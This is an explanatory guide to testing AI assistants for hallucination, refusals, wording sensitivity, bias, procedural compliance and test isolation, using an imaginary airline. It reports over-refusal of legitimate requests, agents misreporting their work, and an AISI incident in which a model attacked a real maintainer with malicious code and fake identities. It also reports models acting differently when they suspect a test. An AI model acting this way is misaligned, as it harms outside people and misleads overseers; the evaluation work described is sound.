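*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis maintains the benchmark, and the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the same as setting *t* at 0.5.

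Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Even the leading model therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it doesn't answer correctly. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the same replies would score about 43.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't correct. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate shows that a model seldom guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but the model may still know very little. A buyer should also look at two figures that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calls coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of questions the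 model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, but the airline's assistant mostly works from documents. Artificial Analysis has a stricter rule for its version of a legal benchmark, in which models also work from documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The airline could copy this rule and fail any answer that invents a fee waiver, no matter how many of the answer's other claims are supported.

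Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and within hours changed the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. A company choosing a model would do better to test models on its own questions than to rely on these figures.

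### Testing both sides of a behaviour

A product that declines everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. A two-sided test set avoids this by including cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gives a small example in which instructions about when to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering questions they should have declined, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

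Anthropic built a test set for web search in its Claude chatbot that included both questions the model should search for, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. Anthropic needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find a good balance.

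The airline can build its own test set by asking each question twice. For example, it can ask what it costs to bring a surfboard, first with the baggage rules in the document store and then without them. The assistant should answer the first time and decline the second. The airline should report the error rates for the two cases separately, because a single overall score can hide a serious fault. If 90 of 100 questions have answers in the documents, an assistant that answers those correctly and makes up answers to the other ten still scores 90%.

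Products also decline requests that look harmful, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones. This seems fairly rare in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open models on 100,000 prompts from real users and found refusal rates between 2.3% and 4.3%. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so the ideal rate isn't necessarily zero.

Needless refusals are much more common in sensitive fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that models refused 20% of legitimate biology research requests and complied only partly with another 18%, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of them but only 52% of the borderline ones, so its refusals were a poor indicator of risk.

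The measured rate of refusing harmless requests depends heavily on the test set. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. A team that used only XSTest might wrongly conclude that its model rarely refuses harmless requests.

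Testers should record which part of the product refused. On another set of difficult prompts in the same work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%, and the provider's filter blocked a further 17.4%. If the airline's filter is blocking refund requests that mention a death in the family, rewriting the assistant's system prompt won't help.

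## Testing how answers change when the input changes

A support check needs documents, and a test of factual accuracy needs an answer key. A tester who has neither can still find errors by sending two related requests and comparing the answers. Suppose two customers of the imaginary airline hold identical tickets. One asks "Can I get my money back?" and the assistant agrees to a refund. The other asks "Am I entitled to a refund?" and the assistant says no. At least one answer is wrong, whatever the policy says.

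### Three kinds of behavioural test

Behavioural testing checks what a system does with chosen inputs, without looking at how it works inside. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to language software in a method called CheckList. Most such software then did one narrow job, such as sentiment analysis, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. With CheckList, testers list the abilities a job requires, such as handling negation or people's names, and write up to three kinds of test for each.

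A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers that target one behaviour. For negation, a template can produce hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food", which sentiment analysis software should label negative. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the result, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the result in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

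Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76% of one set of negation tests. Its result changed in 21% of the tests that switched locations, and sentiment rose in 35% of the tests that added a negative phrase. These figures describe software from 2019 and 2020, but the three kinds of test still apply to current products. Only the first kind, called minimum functionality tests, requires known answers, because the other two use a rule about how the results for two inputs should compare.

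### How a metamorphic relation gives a verdict

Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and testing with one is metamorphic testing. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998 for software whose correct output is hard to determine. Terragni illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 7,319, but does know that −7,319 has the same square. If the program returns different results for the two numbers, it has a fault.

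A metamorphic relation links a condition on the inputs to a condition on the outputs. For a system *f* and two inputs, it has the form

if *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) is true, then *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) must be true.

The tester alters a source input, *x*₁, to make a follow-up input, *x*₂, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as the metamorphic relation requires. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correctness, meaning that every correct system satisfies it. A violation therefore reveals a fault, though it doesn't show which output is wrong.

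In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o received a sentence saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to use only that sentence to say which geological features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", which was correct because the sentence doesn't say what glaciers form. When the paper's testing tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The tool detected the fault from the change in answers, without needing the correct answer.

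The airline can write similar relations for refunds. Suppose the source request comes from a customer who wants to cancel a $300 ticket.

| Change to the request | What must be true of the refund | Results that would violate the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, same meaning | It stays the same | $300, then nothing |
| A different customer name | It stays the same | $300, then nothing |
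| A later cancellation | It stays the same or falls | Nothing, then $300 |
| An added sentence about the weather in Lisbon | It stays the same | $300, then $250 |

The third relation is directional. If *t*₂ is later than *t*₁, then refund(*t*₂) ≤ refund(*t*₁). This holds for both basic tickets, which lose their whole value 24 hours after booking, and flexible tickets, which keep their value until departure. A tester can apply the relation without knowing either deadline.

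Each request should start a new session so that the assistant's memory of the first can't affect the second. The tester must also change the customer's name in the booking record as well as in the message. Otherwise the assistant might rightly refuse the second request because the names don't match, and the test would count the refusal as a fault.

Some relations look right but are wrong. The assistant can refund a $480 flexible ticket immediately, but a $520 one needs an employee's approval. At the end of the conversation, the first customer has received $480 and the second has received nothing, as the policy requires. The relation that a more expensive flexible ticket never leads to a smaller payment therefore holds for the amount each customer is owed, but not for the amount the assistant has paid so far. Before using a relation, the airline should ask someone who knows the policy to look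 for such exceptions.

### The largest study and its false alarms

The largest study of the method on language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations. They implemented 36 of these for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2.

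The experiment included 561,267 test groups, each with a source input and at least one follow-up. The average failure rate across relations was 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, and Hermes 2 had the highest at 21%. Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The relation with the highest rate swapped two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and required the model to name the opposite relationship.

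The researchers examined more than 900 of these failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The sample gave equal weight to each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% isn't the exact share for all the failures. *LLMORPH* reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Most false alarms came from how the input was changed. Unlike negating a number, misspelling a word can be done in many ways, and some of them destroy the meaning. One test changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to "What is the apitpul of Chile?" and still required the same answer. A synonym can also be harmless in one task but not in another. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" leaves a question's meaning unchanged, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may justifiably raise its sentiment score.

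Comparing the outputs caused other false alarms. The tool used a small language model to measure how similar two answers were, and it sometimes missed that two phrases both meant "I don't know". Some questions also have several correct answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer and then the other hasn't made a mistake.

The airline can avoid much of the second problem by comparing decisions instead of text. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) gives rules for deciding whether two customer-service conversations are equivalent. If the agent changed any records, the net changes must have the same effect. If it only answered, the answers must agree on facts such as amounts and eligibility. Differences in wording and harmless extra lookups don't count. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) similarly compares final states, such as whether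 a booking exists. Its input changes include reordered instructions, irrelevant details, and "tomorrow" in place of a date.

An answer can change by chance even when the input stays the same, so a tester should repeat both the original and the altered request before attributing a difference to the wording. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the product and tracking their failure rates over time.

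### Results on newer models

The 2025 study used models that were already old, including a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. More recent experiments have found that newer models are still sensitive to wording, though how sensitive they are depends heavily on the type of change.

For *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos, stray spaces and similar changes to words lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. These figures use the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. Of the altered questions that people and a language model checked, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The paraphrases may have been easier for the models because another language model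 wrote them, which could have made the questions tidier. Customers make typos, so the airline should test messy messages as well as polished rewrites.

A change in average accuracy can understate how many answers change. If ten answers go from right to wrong and ten go from wrong to right, the average stays the same. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly. After a single paraphrase, GPT-5 answered 4% to 10% of them incorrectly, depending on the data set and the paraphrasing model. With five paraphrases of each question, it answered at least one incorrectly for 12% to 26% of the questions. These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers had trained the paraphrasing models to find wordings that cause errors. GPT-5 might also have got some of the questions wrong if asked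 again in the original words.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most closely matches the airline assistant's work. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, simulated airline customer-service tasks and general research tasks. Each task had five rewrites with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most models coped well when tools failed or returned data in a different format, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. The latest models showed only modest improvement. The airline part used 26 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

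Rewording a question doesn't always change how a model behaves. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a language model to reword 285 questions that tested how models make decisions. Two other models checked each rewrite for changes in meaning, and the researchers discarded the 23 that either one rejected. They found no statistically reliable shift in behaviour across the four models tested. Teams therefore need to measure sensitivity to rewording on their own tasks, and screening rewrites in this way can remove those that change the meaning before they cause false alarms.

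### Paired tests for unequal treatment

An invariance test that changes only the group a person seems to belong to tests for unequal treatment. The design comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés, and that those with White-sounding names received more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names.

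*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) applies the design to emergency medicine. Each pair of cases differs in the patient's name and gender but has the same complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies. Another version changes only the gender, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". A third replaces the name with another from the same group, such as Aaliyah for Keisha. This last version gives a baseline for how often the answer changes when the patient's group stays the same.

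Without a baseline, a tester can mistake general instability for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the figure was 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. The same approach found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect real effects.

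The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose the airline sends 1,000 pairs of refund requests that differ only in the customer's name, and the decision changes in 60 pairs. If 31 changes favour one group and 29 favour the other, the assistant is erratic but shows no clear bias. It still needs fixing, because at least one decision in each of those 60 pairs is wrong. If 50 changes favour one group and 10 favour the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

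Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found little sign of bias when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

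Their results also show how a paired test can fail to measure anything. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models always ranked them equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties could not be used as evidence about race. To get a usable result, Vohra and Ravikiran had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality. They also tested their method by planting artificial disparities. It reliably found large ones, but not ones as small as earlier research had reported. The airline could do the same by altering some recorded decisions against one group and checking that its analysis detects the change.

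A name is only one sign of a person's background. The pain-management study cites earlier work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites an analysis of 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on which cue indicated the person's background. A pair that differs only in name can't rule out unequal treatment of customers who write in different dialects. Tests can also compare more than the decision. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compares the quality of the advice that people with different identities receive after the model has agreed to help. For example, two airline customers might both get their $300 while only one gets a clear explanation of when it will arrive.

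### When a product is consistently wrong

A product can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. For example, an assistant that refuses all refunds passes the four relations in the airline's table. Its answer never changes with the wording, the name or the weather in Lisbon, and its refund doesn't rise when the customer cancels later because it is always zero.

In the 2025 study, Cho and colleagues could measure how common this is because they had correct answers for their source inputs, although the relations didn't use those answers. In about 27% of the test groups, the source answer was wrong but the outputs still satisfied the relation. In another 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations flagged only about a quarter of the groups with wrong source answers. The true share may differ because the answer key sometimes listed only one of several acceptable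 answers. In a further 11% of all groups, the source answer was right but the relation failed, often because the altered input exposed a fault that the answer key alone would have missed.

Relations that require the answer to change can catch some consistent errors. If a customer cancels three days after booking and well before departure, changing the ticket from flexible to basic must reduce the refund. An assistant that refuses every refund fails this test. But an assistant that follows last year's policy, which allowed refunds on flexible tickets up to a day after departure, passes this test and the other four. To catch that error, the airline needs at least one case with a known answer, such as a flexible ticket cancelled an hour after departure, which should get no refund.

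Known answers and relations work well together. Once a tester has confirmed that the assistant gives the right refund for one request, every rewording that gets the same refund is also right, provided the meaning hasn't changed. The tester can then use one checked answer to test hundreds of variants. A directional relation usually gives a range instead of an exact answer. If the correct refund on Tuesday is $300, the relation allows anything from nothing to $300 on Thursday, but if Tuesday's is nothing, Thursday's must be nothing too.

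## Testing what the product does, not only what it says

The tests described so far mostly examine text. The imaginary airline's assistant can also issue refunds, so the airline has to test its actions too. That means checking the final message to the customer, the outcome (such as whether the booking database records a refund) and the procedure (whether the assistant followed the steps the policy requires).

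Suppose the policy requires the assistant to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. A customer cancels a $300 flexible ticket, and the assistant could handle the request in several ways.

| What the assistant does | Message sounds right? | Outcome right? | Procedure right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity, pays $300 and confirms it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifies identity and confirms a refund, but never pays it | Yes | No | Yes |
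| Verifies identity and pays $300, but tells the customer the ticket is nonrefundable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pays $300 and confirms it without verifying identity | Yes | Yes | No |

The refund without an identity check has the right outcome only because this customer was genuine. The same assistant would also pay an impostor.

### Why the final message is weak evidence

An agent can break a rule without triggering an error message. It might cancel a nonrefundable booking or accept a customer's claim without checking it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of the failures observed on airline tasks in the tau2-bench benchmark were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no error message appeared.

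An agent's own summary is not enough to establish what it did. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests how well agents follow lengthy standing instructions, found that an agent's report of its work was the least reliable part of the record. In one human-resources task, GPT-5.5 processed an employee's departure without authorisation and described this as completing required actions.

A tester should check the records the agent was supposed to change. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks. When a task involves placing an order, WebArena checks the shop's stored data for the order, because a confirmation page can appear even if no order was placed.

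### How tau-bench and its successors work

The best-known tests of this kind for customer service are tau-bench, from 2024, and tau2-bench, from 2025. Each task gives the agent a written policy, a database, and tools for looking up and changing records. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model. At the end, code compares the database with the expected final state. The test also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

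In some tasks the agent must refuse a request that the policy forbids, and in others it must make a permitted change correctly. In the telecom tasks, the customer has to perform some of the steps on their own device, and for those the agent can only give instructions and check the results.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports these success rates for GPT-5.4 without any extra safeguards:

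| Domain | Tasks | All tasks | Agent must refuse | Agent must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64% | 87% | 43% |
| Retail | 114 | 80% | 93% | 79% |
| Telecom | 114 | 38% | 72% | 18% |

The agent was much better at refusing than at acting, especially in the airline and telecom domains. Since refusing is the correct response in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, an agent that never changed a booking could pass nearly half of them. The overall score also doesn't show inconsistency between trials. GPT-5.4 passed all four trials on only 46% of the airline tasks.

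Telecom is the domain closest to saturation, despite GPT-5.4's score of 38%. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) left it out because the best systems on the public leaderboard already passed about 98% of the tasks. Neither paper explains the gap, but the software around the model can change the score greatly. Kang and colleagues added a second model that tracked the agent's progress through the required steps and gave it instructions for the next step. With this addition, GPT-5.4's score rose to 87% in telecom, 78% in airline and 81% in retail. A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with its setup, and a company that uses the same model in a different setup may get very different results.

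The airline and retail scores leave more room for improvement, though GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models. A perfect score may not be a sensible goal, because some reference answers contradict the written policy.

These benchmarks can also pass an agent that reaches the right result but breaks the rules in the process. The tau-bench paper acknowledges this, giving the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

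### Scoring the procedure separately

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It gives each run one verdict for its outcome and another for its procedure.

For example, under American banking rules, a bank that requires customers to confirm a phoned-in error report in writing must tell them so, and give them the address, when they make the report. Two agents can file identical disputes while only one gives this notice. A test that only compares the databases would pass both, but the customer who wasn't told might not send the confirmation.

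The researchers drew 53 requirements from regulations and wrote a rule card for each. Each card lists the legal source, the conditions under which the requirement applies, the required behaviour, the evidence to look for in the transcript and the check to run. Some checks run in code, such as those on the order of events and the agent's permission to use a tool. An LLM judge checks requirements about language, such as a ban on misleading promises. A run passes on procedure only if it passes every check that applies to it.

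Seven models attempted each task, for a total of 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 runs (69%), but 466 of those (80%) broke at least one procedural rule, so only 14% of all runs passed on both outcome and procedure. In banking, 94% of runs had the right outcome and 6% passed on both.

Scoring the procedure as well as the outcome also changed how the models ranked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed on both outcome and procedure in 21.7% of runs, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.4 reached the right outcome in only 64.2% of runs but passed on both in 20.8%, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

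The procedural standard was strict, because a single failed item, however minor, failed the whole run. The LLM judge also accounted for most of the difference, since it alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs. An expert who reviewed 120 transcripts agreed with 95% of the judge's reported procedural failures, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the gap. But the researchers had used those same transcripts to refine the judge, and their reviewers were software engineers, not lawyers. The results measure compliance with the benchmark's rule cards, not how often the agents would have broken the law. The seven models also didn't include the strongest ones available in late 2026.

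In one CXBench experiment, the result depended heavily on the choice of rules. Normally, the agent prepares a draft and other software submits it once the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 could submit drafts itself, the share of runs that passed on both measures fell from 21% to 1%. Without the checks that applied specifically to direct submission, the share was 18%, too close to 21% to show a real difference.

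### Near misses

A near miss is a run in which the agent skips a required check but the result happens to be right. Kang and colleagues point out that skipping a required step matters even when the agent's later change is permissible, because a later check can't undo the omission. Comparing databases can't detect near misses, because the records end up correct.

Sometimes another part of the system prevents the harm. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a verifier, a second model that approves or blocks each change before it happens. The agent wrongly claimed in one task that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and in another that a flight was available on a certain date. The verifier accepted both claims and approved the changes. The booking system rejected both changes, leaving the database untouched, and both tasks got full marks in all four trials. A tester who also counted rejected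 attempts would have noticed the problem.

Checks on individual steps can miss policy violations too. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every such check and still break the policy as a whole. Suppose an employee must approve any refund over $500, and the airline's assistant refunds a $620 ticket in two payments of $310. Each payment is under the limit, so checking them separately would not show that the refund needed approval. The airline should test the total refunded for each booking as well as the individual payments.

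### Whether to grade the route

Anthropic advises against tests that require a specific sequence of tool calls. It has found that they break too easily, because agents regularly find valid routes the designers didn't foresee. It says grading what the agent produced is often better. For example, a test that required the airline's assistant to read the refund policy before looking up the booking would fail a run that did them in the opposite order, even though the order makes no difference to the customer.

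A company in a regulated industry needs to test the steps its product takes as well as the result, because a bank that omits a compulsory notice has broken a rule even if it files the dispute correctly. Anthropic's example of a refund test includes a mandatory identity check, so its advice allows tests to require some steps. Each company still has to decide which ones.

Few procedural rules require a complete sequence of steps. Kang and colleagues analysed the policies in tau2-bench and found that procedural requirements were common, at 67% in airline, nearly 100% in retail and 98% in telecom. Requirements to follow an ordered workflow were much rarer in airline (5%) and retail (4%), but reached 54% in telecom, where an agent has to diagnose a fault, give an instruction and then verify the result. For most airline rules, it's enough to check that one thing happened before another.

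Before making a step compulsory, the airline can ask whether a law or the written policy requires it, and whether skipping it could do harm in another case even if the result was right in this one. The answer to both questions is yes for the identity check and no for the order in which the assistant looks things up. The airline can then write rule cards like those in CXBench for the steps that matter.

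| When the rule applies | What must happen before payment | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund | The customer passes an identity check | A successful result for this customer in the tool log | Code |
| Refunds on one booking total more than $500 | An employee approves the total | An approval record for the same booking and amount | Code |
| Every refund | The customer agrees to the amount | Clear agreement in the conversation, in any wording | LLM judge |

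The assistant can take any route the policy allows, including one with extra lookups. It passes if the final booking record is correct and it followed every applicable rule. The airline should still report outcome and procedure separately, because a low combined score doesn't show which one needs work.

The evidence has to include the result of a check as well as the fact that it ran. In *HANDBOOK.md*, agents often ran a required check and then acted against its result. Others skipped the check and acted as if it had succeeded. If the airline's test only looked for a call to the identity tool, it would pass an assistant that paid a customer who had failed the check.

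Rules can also be too literal. In one *PolicyGuard* task, the verifier's checklist required a formal offer of insurance after the customer had already declined it. The agent passed all four trials without the verifier but only two with it. In another task, the verifier rejected a customer's clear agreement because it didn't match the expected word. The airline can look for such mistakes by applying its rule cards to transcripts that a policy specialist has accepted, including some in which the agent completed the task in an unusual way.

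Code can enforce some rules without relying on the model. The airline could make its refund tool reject any payment without a successful identity check, then test the tool with ordinary unit tests. But safeguards can block legitimate work. When Kang and colleagues ran the airline tasks with an existing set of safeguards written in code, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 87% to 97% on tasks that called for a refusal, but fell from 43% to 21% on tasks that called for action. A team that tested only forbidden requests would have missed the drop.

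### Clean and isolated test environments

To avoid affecting real customers, the airline can run these tests on a copy of the booking system with fictitious customers and a payment service that moves no money. Each trial should start from the same clean state, because anything left over from earlier trials can distort the results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by previous trials.

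A test can also affect people who have nothing to do with it, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found in July 2026. In an AISI cybersecurity test, models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and had disabled the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

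AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

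A faulty task description contributed in some runs by leading the model to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. But models also took unsanctioned actions in runs with the correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour.

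The internet connection also let one trial influence another. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

### What the model said when asked

In October 2026 AISI published a replay of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the model's summary of its progress from just before it submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

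After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in three models.

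A team can't find out what an agent will do by asking it what it should do. Even if an airline's assistant correctly explains that it must verify a customer's identity before giving a refund, the airline still has to send it a refund request and check whether it verifies identity first.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem was more widespread. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. The other six did so in at most 8% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so in at most 1%.

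It isn't clear that the newer models are safer, because they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs. It might act differently with real tools.

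These were cybersecurity tasks with safety filters switched off, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The results can't be used to estimate how often a customer-service assistant would overstep its instructions. But any test connected to live systems can do real damage, even through an ordinary mistake such as refunding an actual customer's ticket.

### How to check that a test is isolated

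AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Telling a model that it's in a simulation doesn't isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and wasn't discovered until August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

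The airline should check that the test environment is isolated before it tests the assistant. A script inside the environment can try to reach the live booking system, the real payment service and an outside website, and every attempt should fail. The environment should contain no working passwords for live systems, and any email to a fictitious customer should go to a mailbox that the team controls. The airline should repeat these checks whenever it changes the environment. During testing, monitoring should stop a run as soon as the assistant tries to contact anything outside an approved list.

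## Testing long conversations and effects on users

A customer tells the imaginary airline's assistant that she has to land before 6 p.m. to collect her daughter. After twenty messages about seats and bags, the assistant recommends a cheap flight that lands at 8 p.m. A tester who read only that reply would pass it, because it is polite, the fare is correct and the booking would go through.

Assistants often need information from earlier in a conversation. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined two samples of conversations with AI systems. In about half of the conversations, some part of the request appeared only in earlier messages, so a test that sends a single message would omit that part.

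### How acceptable answers add up to a bad conversation

The airline's assistant stopped following an instruction, but it could also keep following one that no longer applies, an error that *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found in leading models. If the customer later says her sister can collect the child, the assistant should start offering evening flights again.

Errors can also build up over a conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks whose requirements grew over eight messages. Depending on the model, functionality that had worked earlier broke in 40% to 73% of tasks, and the models rarely fixed it later.

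An assistant can become more agreeable in much the same way. It may correct a customer's mistake, soften the correction when the customer objects, and accept the mistake after the third objection. Safeguards may weaken too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company was working to strengthen safeguards in long conversations.

Reliance on the product is the hardest problem to see because every reply may be kind and sensible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying pattern as a user becoming exclusively attached to the model and neglecting their relationships, well-being or obligations.

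### How testers build a conversation

The simplest method is a fixed script. The tester writes all the customer's messages in advance, so two versions of the assistant receive the same messages. But these messages can't adapt to the assistant's replies. If the assistant asks for a booking number, the next scripted message may be a question about baggage.

A tester can also supply the assistant's earlier replies and let the product write only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes tests like this, which typically use very long conversations containing bad replies from past models. They show whether a model can recover from bad earlier replies, but not how often it would produce such replies itself.

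A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer. The tester gives it a goal, some facts and a temperament. For example, the tester might tell it to ask for a refund on a basic ticket bought three days ago, get angrier after each refusal, and eventually claim that an employee promised the money. The conversation can go differently in each trial, so the tester needs a pass criterion that works for all of them, such as whether the assistant paid the refund.

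Some scenarios need an expert to write them. For example, an experienced complaints agent could write a case in which a customer mentions a bereavement only in passing, and list what a good reply should include. A simulated user can then act out the scenario.

### The same task, given at once or in pieces

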